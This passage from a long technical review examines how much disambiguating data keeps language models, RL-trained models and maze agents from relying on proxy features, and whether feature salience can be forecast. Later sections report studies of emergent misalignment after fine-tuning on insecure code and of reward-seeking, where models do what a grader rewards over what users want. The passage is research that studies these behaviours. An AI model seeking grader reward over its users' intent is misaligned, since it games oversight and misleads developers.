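The maze agents started with random weights, so how easily they detected the dish depended on the network's design and on how the game displayed the dish. A language model trains on a huge amount of text before its first counterexample, and that training changes which features it detects easily. Lovering and colleagues found that relative salience predicted the threshold for BERT and T5, but they compared finished models with different designs. Isolating the effect of pretraining requires models of one design that trained on different amounts of text.

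### From a million words to thirty billion

For *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. Even RoBERTa-base is far smaller than current language models.

They paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 tasks. One linguistic feature was whether the main verb ends in "-ing". It is true of "Cats who eat mice are purring" and false of "Cats who are eating mice purr", so a model has to work out which verb is the main one. The surface features included whether the sentence contains "the", whether it exceeds a certain length and whether it is in title case. In the ambiguous version of a task, the two features agreed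 in all 10,000 training sentences.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with disambiguating ones, which they call inoculating data. Half of these had only the linguistic feature and half had only the surface feature, so a model that required both features would misclassify some of them. The test sentences came from different templates, and each had exactly one of the two features.

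| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating sentences at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | partly there at 0% |

The compression account lets us roughly convert these shares into bits. Encoding the surface rule's errors in 10,000 sentences takes about 114 bits at α = 0.1%, 295 at 0.3% and 808 at 1%. If the account is right, the linguistic rule was between 295 and 808 bits longer than the surface rule for models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words. With a billion words, the difference was between 114 and 295 bits, and for RoBERTa-base it was close to zero.

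These figures are averages over 20 tasks, and the results depended heavily on the proxy. Most models ignored sentence length even without any counterexamples. Title case was much harder to overcome. When the linguistic feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the proxy was title case, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples, and RoBERTa-base needed 10. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the" even when its presence matched the label perfectly.

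Warstadt and colleagues also trained every model on each feature alone. Most models did almost perfectly, including many that relied on the surface feature when either feature fit the training data. The researchers conclude that a model learns to represent linguistic features early in pretraining but needs far more text to learn that these features matter.

Another possible explanation is that further pretraining keeps making the linguistic feature easier to extract, and the model's preference changes as a result. Accuracy can reach its ceiling while a feature is still hard to extract, as Voita and Titov showed with random tags. Warstadt and colleagues didn't measure description length, so their results can't separate a change in salience from a change in preference. The models also differed in more than the amount of text. The researchers chose a model size separately for each amount, and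 RoBERTa-base trained on news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia.

Later studies have supported the general direction of this effect. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) cites several papers, the latest from 2022, which found that pretraining gives models such as BERT a preference for structural rules over superficial ones.

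### Proxies that are part of the answer

Title case has nothing to do with verbs, so a model can safely learn to ignore it, but it can't safely ignore many other proxies in language. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in a pair of sentences. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change whether the review is positive. But "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" only because of the "not".

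They define two quantities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's label would change if we replaced the feature with something else.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

The director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, because it is often needed for a contradiction but doesn't create one by itself. A model should ignore the name and use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

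Counterexamples can break the correlation between the label and either an irrelevant or a necessary proxy, but the model has to learn something different from them in each case. Joshi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their irrelevant proxy was "!!" at the end of the second sentence. It appeared in 25% of the pairs, and 90% of those had the label "neither". Their necessary proxy was word overlap between the two sentences.

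They then trained models on only one group of pairs, with the labels balanced so that the proxy did not predict them, and tested the models on the other group. For "!!", it made little difference which group a model trained on. For word overlap, a model trained on pairs that shared most of their words did badly on pairs that shared few, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. The two groups require different knowledge. Recognizing that "It stayed cold for the whole week" implies "It stayed cold for the entire week" requires knowledge of synonyms, while recognizing that living in northern Canada implies living in a cold place requires some knowledge of Canada.

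Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could read each proxy from the trained model's activations. Their score, compression, is the number of bits needed to send the proxy's labels without the classifier, divided by the number needed with it. A higher score means the proxy is easier to read.

| Training method | Compression of "!!" | Compression of word overlap |
|---|---|---|
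| Original data | 47.6 | 3.5 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 |

The last two methods keep all the data and give more weight to examples that the proxy predicts badly. Balancing made "!!" much harder to read but had almost no effect on word overlap, which the model still needs. The reweighting methods hardly changed the score for "!!", so the contrast between the proxies comes mainly from the balancing row. "!!" was easier to read than word overlap in every row.

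A synthetic task shows the difference more clearly. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers, like those of Jha and colleagues. In one version, the label was 1 if the first two numbers were equal, and the presence of a 2 in the sequence was an irrelevant proxy. In the other, the label was 1 if either the first two numbers were equal or the sequence contained a 2, but not both. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the presence of a 2 became harder to read from the network trained on the first version. It stayed easy to read from the network trained on the second version, even when the correlation was zero.

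If a proxy is irrelevant to the task, the designer needs enough counterexamples to make the model stop using it. If the proxy is necessary, the model also has to learn how it combines with the rest of the input, which may take separate examples of double negatives, passive sentences and so on.

For the same reason, an experimenter could measure very different thresholds for the same model and proxy by using different tests. On high-overlap pairs whose second sentence did not follow from the first, RoBERTa-large got 93.6% right when the pairs came from MNLI, but 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a model may fail there because it hasn't learned the construction rather than because it relies on overlap.

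### Sixteen examples in a prompt

Users often teach a language model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so its preferences between features come entirely from earlier training.

Si and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3 a prompt with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one task, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. They then tested the models on cases where the rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length or punctuation. In tasks that involved judging pairs of sentences, the base model tended to choose superficial features such as word overlap, while the version trained further to follow instructions preferred the meaning of the sentences.

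The researchers next made half of the examples disambiguating (α = 50%), so the unwanted feature no longer predicted the label. They compared this with other ways of steering the model, such as an instruction, a short explanation after each example, or meaningful labels ("positive" and "negative" in place of 1 and 0). The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the models followed the intended feature. Since the two features always disagree in the test, 50% means no preference.

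| Model and intended feature | No steering | Half disambiguating | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, usual task | 39.5 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 41.1 | 53.9 |
| Instruction-tuned, usual task | 59.1 | 68.5 | 66.2 | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| Base, other feature | 46.9 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 44.5 | 61.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, other feature | 30.5 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 64.3 |

(The "usual task" rows leave out sentiment, where the models already made the usual choice almost every time.)

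Eight counterexamples moved the instruction-tuned model from a clear preference for the usual task to no preference. If α\* is the share of counterexamples at which the model reliably adopts the intended feature, the model never reached it, even at a share where a simple learner would have no reason to use the proxy. When the intended feature was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, counterexamples raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 28.7% to 66.0%, while meaningful labels raised it to 95.5%.

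Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023, and they note other work from that year which found that larger models are better at overriding their prior associations when the examples in a prompt contradict them. So their numbers shouldn't be applied to current models. They also point out that extractability isn't straightforward to extend to in-context learning, so there is no agreed measure of the relative salience of features in a prompt.

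### A hint that is right half the time

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) varies α directly in reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt also contained a hint, such as "Another person suggested D," but the model got a reward only for the correct answer. The proxy is to follow the hint, so a question with a wrong hint is a disambiguating example.

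Each run used 1,600 questions, with eight answers per question and three seeds for each setting. To test whether a model followed hints, the researchers gave it 512 questions with a wrong hint, then changed the hint to a different wrong answer and checked whether the model's answer changed with it.

| Share of wrong hints (α) | After training |
|---|---|
| 10%, 25% or 50% | followed almost every wrong hint |
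| 75% or 90% | changing the hint had almost no effect |

The threshold was above 50%, hundreds of times the share that was enough for RoBERTa-base in the title-case task. About 800 counterexamples in a run of 1,600 questions didn't stop the model from learning the proxy. The true threshold may be above 75%, because a model that ignores hints hasn't necessarily learned arithmetic.

A short calculation suggests why the change falls where it does. Suppose the model ignores the hint at first, picks the right answer with probability q, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options. Training then nudges it slightly towards the hinted option. When the hint is right, the nudge raises the expected reward in proportion to q(1 − q). When the hint is wrong, it lowers the reward by a third as much. The net push towards following hints is therefore proportional to

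q(1 − q) · (1 − 4α/3)

This is positive for any α below 75%, however good the model is at arithmetic. At α = 75%, the hint is right as often as a random guess, and the push disappears.

Pretraining affects the push by changing q. At α = 50%, the push is 0.063 for a model that guesses, 0.030 for one that is right 90% of the time and 0.003 for one that is right 99% of the time. Some versions of the training algorithm rescale the rewards for each question, which would make these differences smaller. Still, a model that can already do the sums gains little from the hint, so it might need far fewer wrong hints to keep pursuing the intended goal. Soubki and colleagues used one small model, so they didn't test this.

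Their main result is an equation for how training changes any trait of a model's answers, such as agreement with the hint:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is the trait's score for a particular answer, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. A trait spreads if the answers that become more likely tend to have it, whether or not the reward depends on it. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Adding up the estimates over training gave final values within 0.033 of the measured change in hint-following. Because the equation needs the model from both before and after each step, it can explain a change but can't predict it or give α\* in advance.

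The equation also implies that training can't spread a trait that the model never shows, since there is nothing to select. What reinforcement learning can amplify is therefore limited by which traits pretraining has made possible and how common they are at the start.

### Narrow lessons and broad ones

Fine-tuning data can also leave open how widely a lesson applies. If developers fine-tune a model on insecure code, "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" both fit every example. The model sometimes learns the broader behavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

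*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a search for training schedules that would teach the narrow lesson. None of the 29 schedules tried on one combination of model and topic improved the model's broad alignment without raising the training loss. This suggests that the narrow lesson is hard to reach by changing the schedule alone. Changing the schedule adds no disambiguating examples, such as helpful, harmless answers to unrelated questions. The experiment therefore measures how strong the preference for the broad lesson is without counter-evidence, but doesn't show how many such examples would overcome it.

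The preference varies with the data. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) finds that misalignment spreads more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure, and that the spread also depends on how difficult the task is for the model. Keeping a lesson narrow would therefore probably take different amounts of counter-evidence for different datasets, even with the same model.

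### A proxy that never loses reward

Some proxies can't be corrected by adding training cases. Suppose developers want a model to do a task well, but it learns to seek whatever its grader rewards. The two goals lead to different behaviour where the grader makes a mistake, but in those cases seeking reward earns more than doing the task properly. Unless the developers change the grader, no training case penalises this proxy, and α stays at zero however much data they add.

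In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They fine-tuned each version on synthetic documents stating that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. According to Apollo Research, an AI evaluation company that ran the study with OpenAI, the results indicate that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking.

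The effect depends on the learner or the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

If counterexamples can't decide the matter, something else has to. In *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, a language model's expected reward on a task is

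p · r + (1 − p) · l

where p is how often it reasons about getting reward, r is how well it does when it reasons that way, and l is how well it does otherwise. Training raises all three. If reasoning about reward helps (r is greater than l), p rises, at a speed proportional to p(1 − p)(r − l). A model that starts with p at 1% gets about 100 times the push of one that starts at 0.01%. Meanwhile the model also gets better at the task by ordinary means, which raises l and can close the gap before p has grown much.

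Training on more kinds of task favors reward-seeking if ordinary skills apply only to the task where the model learned them. Each skill then has to develop separately, while every task reinforces the habit of reasoning about reward. In the toy model, the number of different tasks needed for reward-seeking to win out increases as its starting probability falls, roughly following a power law.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar prediction from a more formal framework. With the same total compute, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In the simplified transformer of *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, variety instead favoured the intended rule, because that was the rule that carried over. Variety could strengthen a proxy when the proxy is the rule that carries over.

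The toy model's result also depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. These assumptions may not hold in a real training run.

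## Can salience be measured before training and used to set the amount of data?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found α\* in the maze games by training dozens of agents and seeing which ones failed. A developer who can do only one large training run would need to know in advance roughly how many disambiguating examples to include. Several measures of salience don't require a full training run. They could be used to predict that one version of a task will need more disambiguating examples than another, or to predict the amount needed, such as 3%. Experiments on classifiers give fair support to predictions of which version needs more, but very little to predictions of the amount.

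### Reading features from an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how well the features of a picture can be decoded from a network with random weights. They generated pictures that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, and recorded the activity these produced in the upper layers of an untrained image classifier. Keeping the classifier's weights fixed, they trained a *decoder*, a single linear layer, to identify the colour, shape or texture from that activity. The decoders identified colour most accurately, then shape, then texture, in both AlexNet (an older classifier) and ResNet-50.

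Next they trained the classifiers on pictures in which two features always agreed. When the features were colour and shape, a decoder could afterwards read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but it read shape much less well, and in some layers worse than before training. When the features were shape and texture, the decoder read shape better than texture. Both times, the feature that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode from the untrained network.

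Those tests measured what a network represents, but a network can represent a feature without using it, so a separate experiment tested the networks' answers. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. An easy linear rule applied to the first half, and a harder rule, which no linear layer can compute, applied to the second half. The hard rule was right 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy rule even when it was right only 80% of the time. If the two rules made their mistakes independently, they disagreed on 26% of the examples in that case, and the hard rule was right in about 70% of those. The easy rule was also more decodable before training.

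This forecast takes very little compute, just one pass of the data through the network and one linear layer per feature. Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, as Voita and Titov showed with random tags. Hermann and Lampinen also didn't look for the share of counterexamples that would reverse a preference, so their results support predicting which feature a network will prefer when both fit the data, but not α\*.

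### Learning each feature alone

A more compute-intensive forecasting method trains a fresh copy of the network to recognise each feature separately and measures how quickly it learns. Lovering and colleagues measured relative salience this way, and it usually correlated with the share of counterexamples their language models needed. If each block of the prequential code doubles the amount of data sent, the repeated retraining takes about as much compute as one training run on the whole set, for each feature and seed. A simpler measure based on validation loss gave similar trends.

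An earlier version of their paper also compared the ratio of the two lengths with the difference between the proxy's length and the intended feature's. The difference predicted the threshold about as well as the ratio did, with a correlation of −0.74 against −0.67 for T5 and −0.84 against −0.82 for BERT. This is mildly encouraging for the compression account, which needs the difference. That account also comes closest to forecasting an actual number, since Marty and colleagues used description lengths to predict how much data small classifiers would need before they switched rules.

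A forecast of how much disambiguating data is needed has to compare the intended feature with the proxy, because a network that can learn the intended feature on its own won't necessarily use it when the proxy is also available.

### Counting pixels and channels

Input statistics, such as the area a feature covers, its contrast and the number of channels that mark it, take almost no compute to measure. Hermann and colleagues used such statistics to predict that the proxy has more influence when a_p μ_p > a_i μ_i. Li and colleagues used variance instead. In their coloured digits, the two directions of greatest variance mainly encoded colour, both before and after they transformed the images with the neural tangent kernel.

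The neural tangent kernel can be used to forecast salience for a particular network. One would compute the kernel for the untrained network on the training data and look for the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that the link between these patterns and the shortcut extends from linear networks to a two-layer ReLU network and ResNet-18. The computation compares every pair of examples, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 examples.

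Input statistics alone can't fully measure salience, because it also depends on the network and optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) varied the brightness of a proxy pixel on pictures of handwritten digits. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent did better than networks trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used pictures that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which predicted the label. Networks with the ReLU activation function relied mostly on the digit, but some other activation functions shifted the preference towards one or the other. A forecast therefore has to use the same network and optimizer as the planned training run.

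Input statistics don't help in the corner maze. No channel marks the corner, and the cheese's channel never changes as long as the cheese is always in the corner, so neither feature has any variance to measure.

### One score for a whole task

In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) propose scoring how well a network's internal activity suits a task by its *Bayesian evidence*. This is the probability that the network and a decoder would produce exactly the right labels, averaged over the decoder's possible settings before it has seen any labels. With eight yes-or-no labels, a very flexible decoder might spread its probability evenly over all 256 possible answers, which gives the right one an evidence of 1/256, or 8 bits. A simpler decoder that can produce only four answers, including the right one, gives it 1/4, or 2 bits. Evidence is highest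 for the simplest decoder that still fits, and Immer and colleagues consider it equivalent to description length in this setting.

Their method also picks the best decoder for each network from a set of linear and nonlinear ones. Across 28 language tasks, the best decoder varied, and for individual words it was rarely linear when the network's activity carried useful information. A linear decoder like Hermann and Lampinen's might therefore underrate some features.

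The method scores everything in the network's activity that helps with the task, so if the proxy and the intended feature both predict the label, it gives a single score that covers both. To compare them, a forecaster would have to compute the score twice, on examples where the features disagree, using each feature's labels in turn. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) makes a related criticism, that a single number isn't enough to distinguish between competing explanations of a bias.

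Immer and colleagues also gave random representations low scores, but this doesn't contradict Hermann and Lampinen, because those representations were noise unrelated to the input. An untrained network has random weights, but it still transforms the picture it is given, so it preserves some information about it.

### Watching the first steps of training

It is easier to detect which feature a network is learning than to predict which one it will learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* describes recording the network's average predictions every few epochs on the largest group of photographs, such as land birds on land backgrounds. A developer can use this kind of monitoring to decide when to stop and add data, but only once training has started on a chosen dataset.

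The same paper's theory does give a forecast, though of a limited kind. If the proxy has strength s_p, the intended feature has strength s_i, and the two agree on all but a share α of the examples, the condition for the network to learn the proxy faster at first becomes

s_p (1 − 2α) > s_i

A proxy twice as strong as the intended feature keeps its early lead until α reaches 25%, and one ten times as strong until α reaches 45%. These values are not α\*, because a network that learns the proxy first may still learn the intended feature later. The mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained with mostly randomly placed cheese went to the corner early in training but to the cheese by the end, so a warning based on its early behavior would have been wrong.

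### Predicting what an agent will choose

For agents, the closest thing to a forecast is Brown and Young's latent policy gradients method. It represents an agent by the values the agent gives to ten colours and shapes, and simulates how training changes them. In the simulation, training on a red cross raises the values of "red" and "cross" until their sum approaches a fixed level, 1.43 in the fitted model. Each feature's value rises in proportion to its fitted strength.

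If values start at zero and we ignore interactions between features, training on a red cross would give the cross (strength 8.9) a value of 0.95 and red (4.5) a value of 0.48. Training on a red diamond would give the diamond (3.5) 0.63 and red 0.81. These values predict that the first agent will go for crosses and the second for red things, and the real agents did so.

Brown and Young fitted 57 settings to 298 agents and tested the method by leaving out a quarter of the training histories at a time. The prediction error on the histories left out was 0.153, where zero is a perfect prediction and guessing that every outcome is equally likely scores 0.368. When they fitted the settings only to agents with one stage of training, the error on agents with two stages was 0.185.

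The method does predict behaviour from a description of training. But the strengths it uses come from agents that Brown and Young had already trained in the same kind of maze with the same network, so a new game would need a new set of trained agents. Brown and Young also never varied the share of disambiguating mazes within a stage, so the method has not produced an α\*.

### Objections to forecasting

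Most of these methods need a list of features, so somebody has to think of the proxy first. In CoinRun, a designer who measured the salience of the end wall would have found the critic's proxy but missed the actor's habit of moving right. Hermann and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of shortcuts to future work. Decoders take little compute, so a designer can at least test a long list, such as the corner square, the area around it and the directions that lead there. Computing the kernel's eigenvalues requires no list, but a person still has to work out what each pattern means.

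The list may also use the wrong categories. A detector for "yellow" would have missed that some maze agents probably looked for one colour channel. Brown and Young found "feature confusion", where training on one feature changes the value of another. In their fitted model, training on a diamond raises the value of a circle a little over a third as much as it raises the diamond's, although no agent trained with circles. Removing these cross-effects raised the model's error on held-out histories from 0.153 to 0.179. Confusion can therefore be measured and included in a forecast, but so far only by training agents first.

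Chance is another problem, because two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different preferences. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that the seed matters more for hard features. In pairs of networks trained on the same task, the correlation in internal activity averaged 0.62 for shape but 0.41 for texture, the hardest feature. A forecast should therefore give the share of seeds that will adopt the proxy. With one dish channel, one cheese channel and no disambiguating mazes, that share should be one half.

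I would take the problem of the dose more seriously than any of these.

A rank correlation across 20 pairs of features isn't enough to set a safe amount of disambiguating data for a new pair. Adjacent nonzero counterexample rates in Lovering and colleagues' tests differed by a factor of two to ten, so a forecast that is off by one step can be off by that factor. Adding a generous margin isn't always safe either, since Chou and Hoang's larger parity networks did worse with more counterexamples.

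In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour also changes the data. Suppose an episode takes 15 steps when the mouse finds the cheese and 128 when it doesn't. If 1% of mazes are distinguishing, a corner-seeking mouse that never finds the cheese in them spends about 8% of its steps there. As it learns to find the cheese, that share falls towards 1%. Methods that select levels by regret change the mixture even more.

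Elliott and colleagues' theory corrects for this by weighting each episode by how much more likely one policy is to produce it than another. The correction works poorly when the policies differ a lot. A mouse that moves at random takes a particular ten-step route to the cheese about once in a million attempts, so its episodes contain almost no information about a mouse that always takes that route. One way to avoid the problem is to measure salience on mazes solved by a program, which requires no policy.

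### A test in the corner maze

The corner game could show whether such a forecast works. The experimenter would make several versions that differ only in how many channels mark each feature:

| Version | Channels for the corner | Channels for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 |
| Marked corner | 6 | 1 |
| Stronger cheese | 0 | 6 |
| Strongest cheese | 0 | 24 |
| Both marked | 6 | 6 |

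The procedure would have five steps:

1. Generate 50,000 mazes with the cheese in random squares. For each one, have a program work out the best first move towards the cheese and the best first move towards the corner.
2. Take the agent's network with new random weights, train it to predict the move towards the corner, and measure the description length with the prequential code. Repeat with new weights for the cheese, and use several seeds for both.
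3. Divide the corner's length by the cheese's to get the relative salience of the cheese in each version, and record the difference as well.
4. Write down the predicted order of α\* before training any agent. The version with the lowest relative salience should have the highest α\*.
5. Train agents on each version with α at 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and find where they start to seek the cheese reliably.

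The detectors predict moves because the corner is in the same place in every maze, so a detector that only had to locate it would need no bits. But to predict moves, both detectors must also learn to read the walls, and the bits they both need for this can hide the effect of salience in the ratio. Suppose the corner takes 50,000 bits and the cheese 52,000. If making the cheese more salient lowers the second figure to 50,500, the ratio rises only from 0.96 to 0.99, while the difference falls from 2,000 bits to 500. The difference may be the better measure for agents.

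The versions would also distinguish between the forecasts. A channel that always marks the same corner has no variance, so a forecast based on variance would rank the marked-corner version the same as the original. The compression account predicts that changing the cheese will matter more than marking the corner, if the corner is already easy. Five versions have 120 possible orders, so a random guess would get the whole order right less than 1% of the time.

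Eight seeds per setting would make 280 runs, or about 190 hours on one GPU if each run takes 40 minutes, as in the dish game. The experimenter could first do a check that takes less compute, measuring the relative salience of the cheese with 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 dish channels to see whether it falls as the dish's influence on the published agents grows. This would not be a true forecast, because the agents' results are already known.

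The detectors have one advantage over the agents. They train on mazes that all have the cheese in a random place, and they are given the right move each time. An agent at α = 1% trains with the cheese out of the corner in only one maze in a hundred, and it gets only a reward. If the predicted order turned out wrong, this difference would be the first thing to investigate.

### The order and the number

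A rough calculation shows how far a forecast of the number can miss. Elliott and colleagues estimated a complexity of 126 for the corner-seeking stage and 329 for the cheese-seeking stage. A run in the corner game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers about 1.6 million mazes. If corner-seeking loses the whole reward in every distinguishing maze, the formula gives

α\* ≈ (329 − 126) · ln(1,600,000) / 1,600,000 ≈ 0.18%

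The observed value was about 10%, more than 50 times higher than the formula predicted. The two games have different walls and training algorithms, and a corner-seeking mouse may lose less than the whole reward, so the formula might do better with complexities measured in the right game. Even then, those estimates come from agents during training, so they would not be available for a forecast made beforehand.

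A forecast of the order could still be right despite an error like this if the error were similar for every version of the task. Three kinds of evidence from classifiers support such forecasts: decoders on untrained networks, description lengths, and the smallest network that can learn each cue, which Scimeca and colleagues found to match their ResNet's preferences. There is less evidence for agents, and some of it is unfavourable. Elliott and colleagues, for instance, predicted the wrong direction for the effect of random cheese placement on when the mouse left its first stage.

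None of the agent studies covered here forecast α\* before training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the number of dish channels in advance but did not use it to calculate how many distinguishing mazes their agents would need. Brown and Young predicted the choices of agents left out of their fit, but not the amount of data that would change those choices.
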